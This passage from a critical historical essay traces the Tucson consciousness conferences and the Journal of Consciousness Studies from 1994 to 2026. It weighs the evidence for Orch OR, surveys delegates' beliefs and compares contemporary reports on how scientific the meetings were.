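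*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, by Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), is the best-known animal evidence. The researchers gave eight male rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and timed how long the anaesthetic isoflurane took to stop each rat from righting itself when turned on its back. The rats lasted 69 seconds longer on average than before the drug, and the researchers timing them did not know which injections contained it. But every drugged session came after the undrugged ones, and rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane. The researchers estimated that tolerance added no more than about 40 seconds, but when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay fell from 37–109 seconds to 13–43. Four rats that never had the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of a longer series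 of sessions.

Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the finding with other microtubule drugs, so anaesthetics may well work partly through microtubules. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, treats this as support for Orch OR, which predicted it. But microtubules also carry materials around the neuron and help regulate its firing, so a drug that acts on them could affect consciousness without any quantum effect. Wiest, whose laboratory did the rat study, also cites brain scans that supposedly detected quantum entanglement in conscious people. No independent group had confirmed those results when Ma and Wang wrote.

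The physicist Lajos Diósi had arrived at the same gravity-based formula as Penrose and added an equation for how collapse happens. His equation implies that charged particles jitter and give off faint radiation, which a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy failed to find in 2021. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, explain that the result excluded Diósi's equation only in combination with Penrose's way of deciding how finely to resolve the position of mass. That combination required a resolution of about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the detector's germanium, and the experiment ruled out anything below 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. A larger detector, XENONnT, has since raised the limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Penrose gave no equation for the collapse and predicted no radiation, so his formula remains untested.

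The new limit still affects Orch OR. Hameroff's calculation depended on atomic nuclei separated by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, but under Diósi's equation and the new limit, mass would be blurred over a distance some 90,000 times larger. Each tubulin would then contribute far less energy. Defenders of Orch OR therefore need a different account of collapse, which they do not yet have. Ma and Wang also repeat Chalmers's 1994 complaint that nobody has said why a given collapse should feel like seeing red.

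### Meditation and other first-person methods

The other shared interest, contemplative practice, needed no new physics. Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist, argued in JCS in 1996 that scientists needed a method, not an extra ingredient, to close the gap between brain and experience. In his method, neurophenomenology, people set aside their assumptions about what they are perceiving and practise attending to how it appears to them. They look for recurring features and describe them so that others can check. Researchers record the participants' brain activity at the same time and use each kind of evidence to refine the other. Monk described this as a turn to Asian traditions, but Varela drew at least as heavily on Edmund Husserl, the German founder of phenomenology.

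Jonathan Shear went further towards religion. In an article directly after Penrose and Hameroff's in the 1996 issue, he proposed that the "pure self", which people supposedly reach through Eastern meditation, might help close the gap between objective science and subjective experience. If people from different cultures do reach a state of awareness without content, that is a striking fact about the mind, but they can report it only afterwards, from memory. It is also hard to see how such a state would answer Chalmers, who was not asking for more examples of experience.

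Varela and Shear brought together work on trained introspection, phenomenology and meditation, with replies from commentators, in *The View from Within*, a 1999 collection that first appeared as an issue of JCS. They emphasized the role of a "second person", a guide or interviewer who helps people describe their experience more exactly. This was meant to avoid the problem faced by introspective psychologists a century earlier, who could not settle their disagreements.

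In the same year Chalmers wrote an essay on the problem for the University of Arizona's bulletin. He called better methods for collecting first-person data, and better notations for recording them, the greatest challenge for a science of consciousness. Observers make mistakes, introspection can change the experience, and nobody can attend to all of it at once. He asked how far one could trust a report from someone in a "red-hot rage". For notation he suggested borrowing from geometry or information theory, since one can at least analyse a colour into hue, saturation and brightness. Like JCS's editors, he hoped scientists would draw on Eastern as well as Western thought, but he wanted the results to connect with brain data.

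Varela's proposal led to experiments. In 2002 Antoine Lutz, Varela and two colleagues published a study of four people who watched a pattern of dots until a three-dimensional shape appeared. The participants first practised describing how ready they had been before each trial. Their reaction times and the synchrony of their brain waves differed according to whether they reported feeling steadily prepared, distracted or taken by surprise. The method was useful because conventional researchers would have treated that variation as noise. But the study found a correlation, and did not provide the remedy for the hard problem that Varela's subtitle had promised.

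The Arizona programme's backers had similar interests. The Fetzer Institute, a Michigan foundation concerned with spirituality, paid for the research grants and hosted a summer school on emotion and consciousness. It also supported Tucson 2000, together with the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation that studies meditation and psychic phenomena. Marilyn Schlitz, research director at Noetic Sciences, had joined the program committee for Tucson II along with JCS's publisher, Keith Sutherland. But the grants went mostly to conventional work. Of the 11 projects in the second round, at least six were ordinary neuroscience or psychology, such as recording single neurons while people's two eyes saw different images. Only one project had "quantum" in its title.

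### Were the editors biased?

Monk accused JCS's editors of favouring theories that would remake the foundations of physics. He also thought they wanted the problem of consciousness to drive scientists "into the arms of a broadly religious point of view". He was right about their preferences, most of which they had stated in the first issue. Chalmers noted at the time that they admitted to liking "radical" ideas.

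The evidence that they kept opponents out is much weaker. They printed Grush and Churchland's attack, and according to Imprint Academic's contents list, articles by Dennett and Hardcastle opened the 1996 issue that also included Shear's article and one by Penrose and Hameroff. The two materialists' articles took up ten pages in total and the other two took up 33, but nothing suggests that the editors imposed those lengths. Monk also claimed that Francis Crick's work hardly came up again in JCS after the first issue, but Chalmers discussed it at length in the journal's most famous paper.

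Susan Greenfield, reviewing the first year for Times Higher Education, saw no bias. She thought JCS "no home for cranks lacking reasoned arguments", and said its authors had so far paid less attention to spiritual, social and ethical questions than to others. She agreed with the editors that first-person experience needs some treatment of its own, but insisted that scientific principles still apply. She was enthusiastic about the journal but showed no taste for mysticism, which makes her a useful witness.

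The journal invited back authors from its first volume for its twentieth-anniversary issue in 2014, and the issue supports Monk's description of its early character. Imprint Academic lists papers by Hameroff and Clarke on quantum theory, Shear on meditation, Forman on "the everyday mystical", and others on God, religion and "unseen worlds". Hameroff wrote that Orch OR might yet connect neuroscience with "more spiritual approaches". Mainstream brain scientists are hard to find on the list, although Hardcastle, the editor who sent the invitations, was a materialist.

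### What the delegates believed

Two Canadian psychologists, Imants Barušs and Robert Moore, surveyed delegates at the 1996 conference about their beliefs and published the results in JCS as *Beliefs About Consciousness and Reality of Participants at 'Tucson II'* (1998). The organisers put the 38-item questionnaire in about 1,000 conference packs, and 212 delegates returned it. The respondents' average age was 50, 56 per cent had doctorates and 32 per cent were presenting at the meeting.

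| Statement | Agreed, % |
|---|---|
| Introspection is necessary for investigating consciousness | 93 |
| Eastern religions have much to offer our understanding of it | 82 |
| Human consciousness would not exist without the brain | 74 |
| A physical explanation of mental events is possible in principle | 69 |
| Extrasensory perception is possible | 67 |
| I have had a transcendent or mystical experience | 66 |
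| Accepted scientific methods are the only proper way to investigate consciousness | 27 |
| Personal consciousness continues after death | 27 |
| There is no reality other than the physical universe | 24 |

Scientific and mystical views overlapped among the respondents. The percentages for extrasensory perception and for physical explanation add up to 136, so at least 36 per cent must have agreed with both. Barušs and Moore thought the respondents fell roughly into thirds: materialists, people who believed in strange events but expected a physical explanation, and people who thought consciousness more basic than matter. They admitted that this division was not rigorous.

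Nearly four-fifths of the delegates did not reply, and those who cared about spiritual matters may have been more likely to do so. About 140 people reported a mystical experience, so the true figure for all delegates could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if no one else had had one, to 93 per cent, if everyone else had. The researchers' margin of 59 to 73 per cent assumes a random sample, which they did not have. Times Higher Education reported the answers as those of "some of the top thinkers", though two-thirds of the respondents were not speaking at the conference. The result is also hard to compare with the researchers' 1986 survey, in which 47 per cent reported a mystical experience, because they had sent that form to academics who might be interested in consciousness, rather than to people who had paid to attend a conference on it.

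Comparisons among the respondents are somewhat safer. Speakers and listeners did not differ significantly on any of the scales, so there is no evidence from the survey that the audience was more mystical in outlook than the speakers, although only about 68 speakers replied. Delegates whose main interest was the brain leaned towards materialism. Those who had come mainly for physics and mathematics were more likely than the rest to doubt that reality is ultimately physical, and scored higher on religious belief.

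## What did the journal's own reporters say about the conferences?

JCS's reporters admired the Tucson conferences at first but grew more critical over time. By 2004 one of them was complaining that the meetings had become dull. Outside journalists mostly had the opposite complaint.

### The editors and the publisher, 1994 to 1998

The first issue of JCS carried a report that described Tucson I as "a seminal event for the future of consciousness studies", and the editors called the meeting a "landmark", as Monk noted. The science journalist John Horgan was amused by the same meeting. In *Flashback*, Horgan (2016) recalled speakers from nearly every science and from "not a few pseudo-scientific ones". The alternative-medicine writer Andrew Weil described smoking dried toad venom with a friend and sharing his hallucinations. Danah Zohar, who wrote *The Quantum Self*, told the audience that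 human thoughts are fluctuations in a vacuum energy that "is really God". Horgan also heard serious argument. When Chalmers raised the possibility of a conscious thermostat, Koch asked how he could even know that Chalmers was conscious.

Two of the journal's editors reported on Tucson II in 1996. They wrote that Dennett spoke "with customary charm and panache" but "failed to convince", and they dismissed Patricia Churchland's talk as a "cabaret show" that avoided the scientific issues. Their highlight was a panel on phenomenology and experiential approaches. They had declared these preferences in their first issue, so their verdict is weak evidence about how well Dennett argued. Dennett told the conference that he felt like a "policeman at Woodstock". Hameroff had made the Woodstock comparison as a compliment in his welcoming speech two years earlier.

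Keith Sutherland, the journal's publisher, covered Tucson III. Whitehead (2004), in *Everything I Believe Might Be a Delusion. Whoa!*, quoted his view that the meeting "lacked some of the excitement of Tucson II". Sutherland explained that the committee had wanted more solid scientific progress and less restating of entrenched positions. He also reported delegates' complaints that alternative approaches had too little room.

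By then the Arizona organisers had a competitor, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), a new society with a more conventional programme. It held its first full conference at the Claremont Colleges in California in June 1997. One delegate who had also been to Tucson II found it smaller and perhaps less exciting, but thought it might be better for serious scientific discussion. The speakers included Koch, Hardcastle and both Churchlands, so the two conferences differed mainly in their less famous speakers.

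### The hunter's report

In the 1998 volume, Sutherland's article is immediately followed by a satire of the same conference, *A Stone-Age Anthropologist Looks at ‘Tucson III’*, by Murinbata and Whitehead. It describes the meeting through the eyes of Tjiniman, a "stone-age hunter" who studies anthropology part-time. Charles Whitehead, a British social anthropologist, presented himself as Tjiniman's friend and helper.

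Tjiniman takes the conference for a ritual and thinks it a poor one. It has no drumming or body paint, and he says the philosophers read their papers aloud because they have bad memories. He compares it to a potlatch, a ceremony at which hosts give away or destroy their wealth, except that the Tucsonites sacrifice ideas. By his account, they tell almost 500 stories in six days, all invented separately and often contradicting one another. Most belong to one of three "great myths": Reductionism, Transcendentalism and Quantum Mechanics. The only performance he approves of is the "Zombie Blues", which Chalmers, Hameroff and Pradeep Mutalik sang and danced at the poetry slam.

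The persona is a caricature of an Aboriginal Australian, and it has aged badly. The criticism behind it has some merit, because a field that produces 500 incompatible papers needs some way of discarding most of them. *Why Consciousness Conferences Are Not Really Getting Us Anywhere* (Murinbata and Whitehead, 2000), a sequel on Tucson 2000, argued that if the conferences made progress, the main speakers of 1998 would have come back to report it. Tjiniman recognised only two, and the organisers had put both in parallel sessions. The test is a little unfair, since organisers may want new speakers, but progress was what Sutherland's committee had asked for.

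### Three views of 2002

Bill Faw, a psychologist at a small college in Georgia, had a much better time. Faw (2002), in *Search For Facts, Truth Or Enlightenment*, joked that psychologists seek facts and don't care about truth, philosophers seek truth and don't care about facts, and Eastern philosophers seek enlightenment and care about neither. The journal also covered the competing ASSC, printing a report on its sixth meeting directly after Faw's, according to Imprint Academic's contents list.

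The psychologist Susan Blackmore spoke at the 2002 conference and reviewed it for *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Her review, *Crossing the Chasm of Consciousness* (Blackmore, 2002), mentions "assorted weirdoes" in its first sentence but is mostly about experiments. Paul Bach-y-Rita described a woman, blind from birth, who learned within hours to see and handle objects through a stimulator on her tongue. Mriganka Sur had rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to what would normally become the auditory cortex, which then organised itself much like visual cortex. The philosopher Alva Noë argued from such cases that an experience is visual because of how the animal uses the input, regardless of which neurons are firing. Blackmore thought this seriously challenged the usual view that people experience a detailed picture built by the brain. She expected the microtubule theory to fail, and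 she doubted the evidence for "presentiment", in which people supposedly react to an arousing picture before they see it.

Looking back on the same meeting, Whitehead saw the triumph of "cognocentrism", his word for treating minds as separate information processors. His 2004 report supports this with totals from his copies of the books of abstracts and his own classification of the plenary talks. The 2006 figures come from Faw's next report, and their total is an estimate based on 26 plenary talks, 169 posters and 21 parallel sessions with about five speakers each.

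| Conference | All presentations | Plenary talks | Materialist or cognitive, according to Whitehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Almost 500 | 35 | 27 (77%) |
| 2000 | Under 450 | Not given | Not given |
| 2002 | About 400 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| 2004 | 270 | 24 | 20 (83%) |
| 2006 | About 300 | 26 | Not given |

The conference clearly shrank, and Whitehead noted that it also lost a day between 1998 and 2004. The evidence that it narrowed is much weaker. The dominant group's share of plenary talks rose from 77 to 83 per cent, a difference of one or two talks in a programme of 24, and he described that group a little differently each time. But the number of plenary talks from outside the group fell to four in 2004, from eight in both 1998 and 2002. That may explain why Whitehead, who said he fell asleep once in 1998 and eight times in 2004, felt the change so strongly.

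Whitehead reasonably complained that he could not recall a plenary talk on social or developmental psychology, although he and others believed that self-awareness develops through dealings with other people. He was far less demanding about parapsychology. When Gary Schwartz reported that spirit mediums scored 83 per cent for accuracy, against 36 per cent for guesses, Whitehead accepted that the experiments had ruled out fraud and wishful thinking.

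Schwartz's comparison between neuroscience and television repair impressed him most. Neuroscientists record the brain's activity, stimulate it and study damage to it. Repairers do much the same to a television, yet nobody concludes that the set creates the programmes, so perhaps the brain only receives consciousness. The comparison shows that these methods cannot strictly rule out that the brain is a receiver. But a brain injury can change a person's judgement and character, whereas a faulty television loses colour or sound without changing the plot.

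### Too tame or too strange?

In *Are We Studying Consciousness Yet?*, Faw (2006) began by asking whether Whitehead was right that Tucson had become too tame. He put attendance at about 850, including some 300 students, and thought the students might be the conference's greatest achievement. His title came from a talk by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. When people notice a word on a screen, activity spreads across much of the brain, but when experimenters mask the word so that nobody notices it, the activity stays at the back of the brain. Many researchers treat the difference as a sign of consciousness, but Lau warned that it might only show the brain processing more information. When another speaker asked whether anyone agreed on what consciousness means or how to measure it, Lau said that nobody did.

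Faw also argued with the speakers. Giulio Tononi proposed that consciousness is integrated information, which he measures with a quantity called phi. Phi is high in a network whose parts do different things but can still influence one another. As evidence, he described sending a magnetic pulse into the brain. In people who are awake, the resulting activity spreads widely and lasts about 300 milliseconds, but in deep sleep it stays local and fades within 150. Faw objected that all of Tononi's comparisons involved living brains, so they cannot show that the same pattern of connections would be conscious in silicon, as Tononi's theory implies. This objection is sound, and it leaves open the possibility that integration is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

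Faw conceded that the main talks seemed to confirm Whitehead's fears. Three of them, by Lau, Tononi and the philosopher John Searle, largely repeated what the same speakers had told the ASSC the year before. He found evidence that "Tucson was still Tucson" mainly in the question periods. One woman told the neuroscientist Michael Bennett that near-death experiences prove the mind can work without the brain. "That would not help me in my research," he replied. Marilyn Schlitz of the Institute of Noetic Sciences was an exception among the speakers. She described experiments in which people's compassionate feelings supposedly changed the bodily responses of cancer patients in another room. When someone asked for the results, she said she had not expected questions about data.

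Whitehead and Faw therefore disagreed less than they seemed to, because Whitehead was counting plenary talks while Faw was also listening to the audience. Whitehead had noticed that the audience's views differed from the speakers'. When the psychologist Daniel Wegner asked delegates in 2000 whether free will is a delusion, those who still believed in free will narrowly outnumbered those who didn't.

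The argument started again in 2016, when Horgan returned to Tucson. In the first of four dispatches, he complained mostly that he could not understand the speakers. He found one philosopher so unintelligible that he stopped taking notes. In other dispatches, he wrote that the conference had more "woo", or spooky pseudoscience, than in 1994. George Johnson took a similar view in *Science of Consciousness Conference Is Carnival of the Mind* (The New York Times, 2016).

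Gregory Nixon, who reported for JCS on the 2017 conference in La Jolla, California, rejected the charge. Nixon (2017) pointed out in *The Legacy Conference* that the 1994 meeting had plenary sessions on parapsychology and hallucinogens. He wrote that by 2017 such topics had moved to the parallel sessions, and most plenaries were "scientific to the point of leaving me restless".

Nixon was probably right that neuroscience filled most of the main programme, but his own notes show that it still included woo. In one plenary session, Daniel Sheehan of the University of San Diego argued that the future can affect the present. The psychiatrist Peter Fenwick then presented a meditation teacher who was said to glow with a light that only some people can see, and which a video camera did not fully capture. Deepak Chopra, the New Age author, spoke in another plenary, and his foundation was a sponsor.

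### Penrose against Bach

Machine consciousness was already a topic in 2002. Blackmore heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that each person is a pattern that engineers might soon copy into a machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks showed Kismet, a robot whose social behaviour came from simple abilities with no central control. In 2017 Nixon went to a Monday workshop and a Tuesday plenary session on machine consciousness.

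Penrose, then 85, again argued from Gödel's theorem and quantum physics that no computer could understand meaning or be conscious. He added a chess problem that he believed computers could not solve, though Nixon noted that experts disagreed about it. Joscha Bach, a German artificial intelligence researcher, spoke next and said that "minds are best understood as computational, hierarchical systems". At the plenary Bach added that understanding and meaning are themselves computations, and Penrose disagreed again. If Bach is right, a program could understand, and Penrose could no longer use understanding as the example his argument depends on.

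Hartmut Neven of Google's quantum computing laboratory wondered whether engineers could reproduce Orch OR in a quantum computer. Paul Verschure, who works on robots, thought that conscious machines were a long way off, and showed clips of humanlike robots falling over. Neven replied that early flying machines had not looked promising either.

Then Michael Remler, from the University of California, Davis, asked from the audience what any of this had to do with subjective experience. He said the speakers were addressing the science of mental complexity. Remler was raising the hard problem, which neither side had answered, and Nixon thought he got only "hand-waving answers". Nixon is less reliable on the argument itself, because he admitted that he tended to "zone out with numbers" and soon stopped following the mathematics.

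### How critical were the reports?

Most of the reporters had ties to the conferences. Sutherland helped to plan the programme, Whitehead gave papers, and Faw hoped that his article would persuade readers to sign up for 2008. Anthony Freeman, who had guided Faw's earlier review, was due to run a workshop on presenting papers in 2006, but an editor reported in a cheerful JCS footnote that it did not go ahead for lack of support.

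The journal gave Whitehead 21 pages to say that the conferences were "not doing their job". It clearly let its reporters attack the ideas they heard, but they said much less about who chose the speakers and who paid.

Nixon remarked on how many of the neuroscientists on the programme supported Orch OR. When the physicist Matthew Fisher refused to answer a question about microtubules, Hameroff used his position as chair to announce that researchers had observed quantum effects in them. Nixon also walked out of a session by members of the Dayalbagh Educational Institute, an Indian religious body and a major sponsor, because he thought the speaker was preaching.

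Nixon was too trusting of Hameroff's account of the conference's biggest upset that year. The organisers had planned to meet in Shanghai but moved the conference to California within a month or two. Hameroff told Nixon at a reception that their Chinese partner, Crystal Globe, had attempted a "hostile takeover" and wanted to put the word "Technology" in the conference's name. Nixon printed this with supporting details from Hameroff's fiancée but no reply from Crystal Globe. In a more critical 2018 feature for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, the journalist Tom Bartlett wrote that Hameroff decided who would speak, and that some researchers wanted the conference shut down because they thought it was damaging their field.

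### After "Toward"

At the closing session in 2004, Chalmers said people had asked him whether it was time to drop "Toward" from the conference's name, but he thought this would be premature and somewhat hubristic. By 2016 the organisers had dropped it. Nixon knew that nobody had explained how consciousness arises in a physical universe, but he decided the meeting had earned its new title because so much of it was science. His defence is reasonable, since a science can exist before it has answered its main question. But Lau's admission that researchers did not agree on how to measure consciousness was a good reason to keep the old name.

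Chalmers's part in the conferences shrank. In 2006 he was working in Australia, but Faw still saw him in "as big a public role as ever". In 2016 he appeared on stage with Chopra. A year later, when the conference moved to California, he stayed in China, and a rumour spread among delegates that he was protesting. Hameroff denied any ill feeling and told Nixon that Chalmers had promised to speak there. According to Bartlett, Chalmers helped to organise the meetings until they moved too far from the scientific mainstream.

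The University of Arizona dates the Center for Consciousness Studies to 1998 and a seed grant from the Fetzer Institute. The centre still hosted the conference in Tucson in April 2024. By September 2025, when the University of Arizona's *The Science of Consciousness 2026* (2025) invited abstracts for the following April, the Arizona Astrobiology Center had taken over as host. Hameroff and his colleague Abi Behar-Montefiore still ran the conference. They announced on the University of Arizona's *The Science of Consciousness Conference* page that it no longer had any connection with the old centre or its college. Their scientific reason for the new home was that life and consciousness may have related origins.

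Whitehead would have had less reason to complain that the planned programme was tame. The University of Arizona listed two plenary sessions on the origin of life, two on neuroscience, and one called "Psi and UAP", meaning psychic powers and what people used to call UFOs. By contrast, the *Speakers* page for the competing ASSC's 2026 meeting in Santiago, Chile, lists keynote speakers mostly from university departments and institutes of psychology and neuroscience.

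The College Fix's *U. Arizona cancels major conference after speakers named in Epstein files* reported that the university called off the April meeting after several speakers were named in newly released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and that the conference's leader had received funding from Epstein in 2017. Being named in the files is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. In its announcement, the university said only that the conference was "no longer feasible".

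The organisers then rescheduled it for San Diego on 11–16 October, according to the Institute of Noetic Sciences' *The Science of Consciousness 2026*. In July, Delorme (2026) announced in *Consciousness Takes Center Stage* that the institute, which had supported Tucson 2000, had signed up as a gold sponsor.

JCS may no longer cover the Tucson conferences. It covered at least nine of the ten held between 1994 and 2012, counting the 2000 satire, another report by Faw in 2010 and a 24-page account of the 2012 conference. The latest known report is Nixon's, from 2017.
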